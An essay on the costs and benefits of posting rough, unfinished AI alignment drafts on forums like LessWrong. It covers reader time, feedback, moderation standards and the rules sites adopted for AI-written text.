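The EA Forum holds Draft Amnesty weeks, when members can post drafts that they might otherwise never finish. One contributor used the event to post a piece on moral reflection that was mostly two years old. The contributor still cleaned it up first, though participants were free to skip the editing.

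*Publish first writing* (2026) makes the most extreme recommendation, which is to publish a post in the same session it was started and edit it "someday". An update an hour later reported a second success. Success meant publishing a post, so the experiment can't show whether the posts were any good.

### Would a private draft do as well?

An author who wants criticism could send a draft to a few colleagues instead of publishing it. *A survey of tool use and workflows in alignment research* gives some figures on how researchers get feedback. A team from the training program AI Safety Camp announced it on March 22, 2022, four days before Gao's first note. The team, which wanted to build software for alignment researchers, got 22 responses. About half of those who answered used the Alignment Forum as their main outlet.

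When the team asked where people got most of their insights, the most common theme was talking to others, followed by reading and then writing. This is a reason to share a draft privately, or just talk the idea through, instead of publishing it. But one respondent who found discussion the most valuable activity spent less than 2% of their time on it because they "still lack the network". For someone in that position, a public post may be the easiest way to reach people who can judge the idea.

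The survey also gives some support to Gao's claim that writing helps. One person spent 45% of their time writing and editing blog posts, and said that much of this was working things out. Another found that writing for an audience forced them to clarify their assumptions. A third used writing to sharpen ideas they already had but rarely got new ones from it. These are individual answers, and the ranking of themes is rough because one of the organizers used GPT-3 to pick out the main points. Respondents named slow writing and difficult editing among their bottlenecks, which suggests that Jozdien's trouble was not unusual, but nobody measured how much time the rough format saved.

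At least one of Gao's updates came out of a private discussion, and the posts drew little public response. Gao's first eight notes averaged fewer than two comments each, as did Mini's five dated posts, and colleagues could easily have given that many comments privately.

Still, a few comments can be enough to expose flaws in an idea. In the post on instrumental convergence, Mini suggested exploiting the tendency of very different agents to seek power. Two copies of an AI would see different parts of the same world and would have to pick the same object without seeing it directly. If they matched, they would go free in simulated universes, and if they failed, they would lose their power to act. Mini used the example of AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. A commenter pointed out that such an agent could create the universes for itself. Mini called this "a great point"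 and admitted forgetting about the unlimited computing power. In reply to another question, Mini also conceded that the proposal depended on being allowed to choose the environment.

A colleague who knew AIXI might have caught the mistake too, but Mini would have had to know whom to ask. Something similar happened in 2026, when papetoast used *papetoast's Shortforms* to share a paper's estimates of the sizes of leading AI models, while admitting to having no feel for their accuracy. A reader's draft reply about problems with the paper "ballooned into a full investigation" that drew in a second person.

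Wentworth had already heard Soares's main objections by the time Soares published his review. The two had spent about 36 hours traveling together, with Soares asking questions throughout, and they had also argued online. Publishing the review therefore mostly helped other people who were deciding whether to build on Wentworth's work. A private draft can't help those people, and it can't do what Mini and Shah wanted from a link either. But Tan suspects that AI companies have a store of alignment findings they can never publish, because the findings reveal too much about how the companies train their models.

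### Does publishing early commit the author?

Defending an idea in public might make it harder for an author to give up, but these posts show little sign of that. Gao withdrew claims in updates to several notes, Mini conceded the point about AIXI in the comments, and Shah changed a term when Filan suggested a better one. But all three had said their posts were tentative, and they may change their minds easily anyway. It would also be hard for readers to tell if an author had quietly become attached to a weak idea.

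The authors seem to have worried more about upkeep. When Shah wrote a comment against using "burden of proof" as a standard for what to believe, Raemon, another LessWrong user, suggested that Shah make it a full post, warn that it wasn't yet well argued, and update it as people raised objections. Shah replied, "I don't really want this responsibility", and invited Raemon to post it instead. A warning like Gao's would have disclosed the argument's weakness, but Shah didn't want the work of maintaining the post.

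Even a shortform doesn't always remove the sense of obligation. After the investigation into the model sizes, papetoast felt responsible for trying to clear up any misinformation, even if it was accidental. The commenter who worried about diluting an account described another sort of obligation, which came from publishing "X, part one" and then putting off part two when they could have written about something else.

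Gwern Branwen avoids some of this by preferring wikis to blogs and treating publication as "just another edit" (*Gwern's 2025 Inkhaven Writing Interview*). Readers expect a wiki page to change. A forum post has a date and gets most of its attention in its first few days, so many people who read the original version of one of Gao's notes probably never saw the updates.

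## What rough posts cost readers and how the cost is limited

When Gao leaves out the background to an argument, every reader who lacks it has to find it or work it out. Olah and Carter's *Research Debt* (2017), an essay in the online journal Distill, is about this kind of extra work. The name comes from "technical debt", the programmers' term for shortcuts that save time at first and make more work later. If an author takes *a* hours to explain an idea and each of *N* readers needs *b* hours to understand it, the total is *a* + *bN* hours, and increasing *a* usually lowers *b*. Olah's average blog post had over 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second would save about 30 hours.

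Few alignment posts can have an audience like that. Suppose a writer skips 10 hours of editing and each reader needs five extra minutes as a result. With 120 readers, the audience loses as much time as the writer saves, so skipping the editing saves time overall only if fewer people read the post. Five minutes is a lot for Gao's notes, most of which take two to four minutes to read. With two extra minutes per reader, the break-even point rises to 300 readers. It is hard to tell from outside whether leaving Gao's notes rough saves time overall, because points and comments don't show how many people read a post.

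If the writer would otherwise have published nothing, which was roughly Gao's situation, posting a rough version saves no editing time. The post is then worthwhile only if the idea is worth all the time people spend on it. If 120 people spend eight minutes each, the post takes 16 hours in total, and it makes up for that time if it saves two researchers an eight-hour working day each.

A label can also reduce the extra time readers spend. Suppose 200 people see the title and 160 of them skip the post because of the label. The other 40 spend 200 extra minutes between them. If all 200 take five seconds to read the title and decide, that adds about 17 minutes, and the total is still far below 600. Without the label, all 200 might have read the post and spent 1,000 extra minutes. But some of the 160 who skipped it might have been able to use the idea.

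All these figures hold only if editing would have made the post clear. Olah and Carter think a good explanation often transforms an idea instead of just polishing it, and that this can take as much effort as the original discovery. They also think people who can't explain an idea well often don't understand it well. Gao was still confused about many of the questions in the notes, so 10 hours of editing might have made the sentences smoother without resolving the confusion. Olah and Carter accept that young ideas are messy, like early prototypes in engineering, but object that researchers so often leave them that way.

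### Standards of argument

Rough posts might also make the reasoning on a forum worse, and saving time wouldn't make up for that. Readers can start to treat an author's guess as common knowledge after a few people have linked to it, because people who repeat it tend to leave out the hedges. Writers might also feel less need to check a post once they have warned that it may be wrong.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, criticized LessWrong's standards in comments on a shortform page in 2020. He pointed out that huge numbers of academics spend their careers on research and still produce many results that don't replicate. He said LessWrong was trying to answer harder questions by writing better blog posts and hoping that a few of the best ideas would last.

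One commenter replied that any search for truth needs a stage for half-formed thoughts. Ngo expected that stage to consist of literature reviews, lists of open problems and attempts to question basic assumptions, and didn't see much of this on the forum. The commenter thought these came later, after many conversations in which people tried to put an intuition into words and saw where it failed. Another commenter warned that with stricter standards the forum would lose some good posts as well as mediocre ones, because people who write both would get discouraged and give up.

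Ngo was mostly talking about subjects other than AI safety, about two years before Gao's first note. In the same discussion, Ngo withdrew the strongest version of the claim, that standards were too low for any solid progress, and said instead that they were low enough to be an important bottleneck. Ngo wanted people to treat an appealing speculation as a hypothesis, do the work to test it, and combine related ideas so that newcomers wouldn't have to learn each one separately. The [ASoT] label helps only with the first of these, and the other two take much more work.

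Ngo later criticized shard theory, a topic closer to Gao's subject. According to this theory, training gives an agent many "shards", each of which steers it toward something in particular situations. A baby rewarded for drinking juice might first learn to grab juice it can see, and later to turn around for juice it knows is behind it. Ngo objected that this was neither a theory nor even a hypothesis. In Ngo's view, it mostly restated the common opinion that neural networks are collections of heuristics and skipped the interesting question of how heuristics combine into an agent that pursues goals.

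One of the theory's developers agreed that there was a substantial gap. The developer had further ideas but had burned out before getting past the introductory material, partly because people who didn't seem to understand the theory kept saying they already knew it. Experiments seemed like a better use of the developer's time. Olah and Carter describe the general case, where a few people have a much more developed version of an idea than the public one. Here the rough public version drew criticism that a fuller one might have answered, and that criticism helped discourage its author from writing the fuller one.

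In March 2023, the LessWrong user lc proposed a tougher standard in *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism*. "POC || GTFO" is a computer security slogan that roughly means "show a proof of concept or go away", and "wordcelism" is slang for relying on skill with words. The post opens by describing a bias in how people judge predictions. Someone who vaguely predicts that interesting things will happen will eventually be right, and may get credit for it.

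Requiring demonstrations would suit some of Gao's notes better than others. Google's accidental penalty on a model's written reasoning demonstrated much of the fifth note, but more than four years later. It is hard to imagine an experiment that could test the eighth note's claim that no achievable process of reflection does better than HRH. If Gao had needed to wait for demonstrations, the fifth note would have appeared too late to warn anyone, and the eighth might never have appeared.

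There is no sign that Ngo or lc had Gao's series in mind, and nobody seems to have published a criticism of the [ASoT] format itself.

### Warnings, summaries and shortforms

The [ASoT] prefix saves time only for readers who recognize it, and two of Gao's posts don't have it. An epistemic status can give more detail, but readers have to open the post to see it, and people who summarize the argument usually leave it out. Gao similarly wrote in a later comment about reading in general that relying on the headline or summary works perhaps half the time, and that the other half of the time readers miss an important caveat or a huge simplifying assumption.

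A summary by the author is still one of the easiest improvements to make. In the comments on LessWrong's 2023 post *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, one user had no objection to posting "a stream of consciousness or an incomplete draft", but wanted authors to spend at least five minutes summarizing it in a paragraph at the top. If the paragraph takes five minutes to write and saves each reader one minute, five readers together save as much time as the author spent. Gao included a summary in the seventh and tenth notes.

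Some AI companies attach similar warnings to early results. Anthropic's interpretability team began publishing regular updates in 2023 and asked readers to treat them like a colleague's preliminary remarks at a lab meeting. In 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team posted short findings on the Alignment Forum and said they hadn't met its bar for a full paper. These notes mostly report experiments, so other researchers can check them in ways that don't work for Gao's arguments. They also carry a company's name, which may make readers trust them too much despite the warning.

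Writers can also post rough thoughts somewhere less prominent. Gao opened a shortform page in May 2022, between the seventh and eighth notes, and was still using it in 2026. The entries cover much more than alignment. One lists lessons about research, starting with the rule that a surprising result in your own experiment is 80% likely to be a bug. Others are about how to have a good social life and what Gao learned from talking to a vegan campaigner. Gao writes the entries in lower case and sometimes begins with "theory:" or "hypothesis:", which serves as an epistemic status.

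Gao hasn't said that the shortform page replaced the series, though it suits the same habit of posting early, and readers know roughly what they will find there. But shortform entries have no titles, so someone looking for work on a particular subject can easily miss them. Ngo, for example, wrote the remarks on standards without having time to lay out all the arguments. The replies led to a more careful claim, but the result is spread over a long thread that few people would find by searching.

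### Votes and later distillation

Early readers can warn later ones by voting a post down, but they still have to read it themselves. Ruby, a member of the LessWrong team, wrote in *LW moderation* (2023) of always being sad to see an awful post with a score of −20, because several people had wasted time reading it and voting it down. A low score makes a post less visible, but the post can still turn up in search results, on subject pages and in the list of all posts.

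Votes on a new post also come before anyone knows whether the idea will last. LessWrong addresses this with a yearly review, in which users pick out the older posts that have held up best, and the site features about fifty of them. This suits rough posts in one way, since people can judge an idea by what others did with it. But the review takes place at the end of the following year and leaves out most posts, so it is little help to someone deciding now whether to read a note with 26 points.

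Distillation would save later readers effort. The AI Alignment Forum's *Distillation & Pedagogy* page, which cites Olah and Carter's essay, treats it as part of how a field should work, alongside discovering new ideas. But it is hard to find people to do it. Olah and Carter argue that non-experts can't, because refining an idea takes creativity and a deep understanding of it. In their experience, most good researchers would rather pursue new results. People who do want to distill research have no career path, and others don't see the work as a real contribution.

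Gao planned to write the distillation personally, which avoids having to find an expert but depends on Gao returning to old notes. Gao sometimes did this on a small scale, as in the follow-up on wireheading, but none of the ten posts in the series is the general account that Gao hoped to write.

### Stricter moderation from 2023

LessWrong's moderators became stricter in spring 2023, about a year after Gao's first notes. AI was in the news, the site's traffic had doubled in a year, and the team thought the quality of new submissions had fallen. Ruby compared moderation to a classification task with a fixed error rate, in which letting in fewer bad posts means turning away more good ones. The right balance, in this view, depends on how many new people are arriving. Ruby rated quality on a scale from level 0, for spam, to level 7, for the work of the best researchers. Until then, moderators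 had accepted anything from a newcomer that was reasonably well written or at least earnest, which was level 2. They planned to raise the bar to somewhere between 2.5 and 4, where 4 meant that a post went beyond beginners' questions.

The team already reviewed every new user's first post or comment before it went live. It now rejected more of them, and LessWrong's *[New] Rejected Content Section* announced that anyone could see the rejected content, usually with a reason. The standard reasons included an unclear opening, muddled reasoning and not addressing earlier discussion. The announcement advised newcomers to start with something short, so that they wouldn't write thousands of words before learning of a serious problem.

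Gao's notes are short, but several start in the middle of a technical discussion and don't explain why it matters. A newcomer who posted something similar in 2023 could easily have run into trouble for opening that way. One moderator openly acknowledged this double standard, and wanted to know that people could follow a generally good rule, such as explaining the point at the start, before letting them break it. This made rough posting easier for people with a track record than for newcomers, who may need public comments more.

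Moderation also has drawbacks. Ruby expected the team to reject some valuable work by mistake, and a comment that waits for approval may appear after the conversation has ended. According to a LessWrong rejection notice, the site gets "lots of AI essays/papers every day" and the team can't review them all thoroughly.

### Polished text without the effort

Writers can now produce a polished post in minutes with a language model. LessWrong adopted its first policy on such text by March 2025. The site asked established users to spend at least one minute on every 50 words they wrote with AI help and to vouch for everything in the result. First-time writers couldn't use AI text.

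The team replaced these rules in 2026. Authors must now put text that a model wrote or substantially revised in a labeled block, but they can still use models for research or light editing without a label. Software checks new posts and automatically rejects those that look too much like unlabeled AI writing, including posts by established users. The LessWrong team argues that people read a post partly to learn what its author believes, and that a sentence written by a model can mislead them by sounding more confident than the author is.

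Gao's rough notes do rather well by this standard, since they show which claims Gao was sure of and which were guesses. The LessWrong team warns that when a language model edits a post, it often rephrases claims and adds qualifiers in ways that change the meaning, and that authors can easily miss this. In a note that consists largely of tentative claims, these changes could matter more than the time readers would save by having tidier sentences.

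One commenter on the new rules called writing something yourself "a proof-of-work", meaning evidence of the author's effort, and said that using a model greatly weakens it. The EA Forum (2026) gives a related reason for its own policy. Its moderators had seen many posts that looked worth reading but contained no ideas, or only a couple of bullet points' worth surrounded by repetition. Good prose used to be some evidence that the author had thought about a subject for hours, but it is now much weaker evidence, so readers can't sort posts by polish as easily as they could in 2022. Roughness isn't good evidence of thought either, since careless people also write rough posts.

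The number of posts adds to the problem. By one user's count, LessWrong accepted 507 posts in February 2026, or about 18 a day, compared with about ten a day when Gao's series began. In *Wholly AI-generated posts should not be allowed*, a daily reader of the EA Forum says they face 15 to 20 new posts a day, many with long, vague titles that take a minute to understand. At that rate, even deciding what to skip becomes tiring, and the five seconds in the illustrative sum above are far too few. Sites that host research papers before peer review have the same problem. engrXiv's *AI slop* (2025) reports that AI-written submissions have massively increased the work of its volunteer moderators, and blames these submissions for burnout.

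Labels for AI text have had practical problems. The EA Forum first asked authors to disclose their use of AI. Some people who hadn't used it to write anything added unnecessary disclosures, while others posted low-effort AI text and claimed to have edited it substantially. In July 2026 the forum began labeling posts automatically, based on a detection program's score. On LessWrong, several readers complained that they could hardly tell the new blocks for AI text from ordinary text, and one reader who could tell them apart mostly skipped the AI blocks. People who post rough notes have less reason to hide what they are doing, but they also have to judge their own work and may do it badly.

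A commenter in the same discussion was two-thirds of the way through a long series of posts, dictating them and having Claude clean up the transcripts. At first the commenter saw no loss of quality and worried that the new rules would require a label on all of it. In a later update, the commenter called the cleaned-up transcripts "basically useless". They would have been a reasonable explanation for the commenter three months earlier, who already knew most of the background, but hardly anyone else could have followed them. The commenter kept them as an outline and rewrote nearly every sentence by hand.
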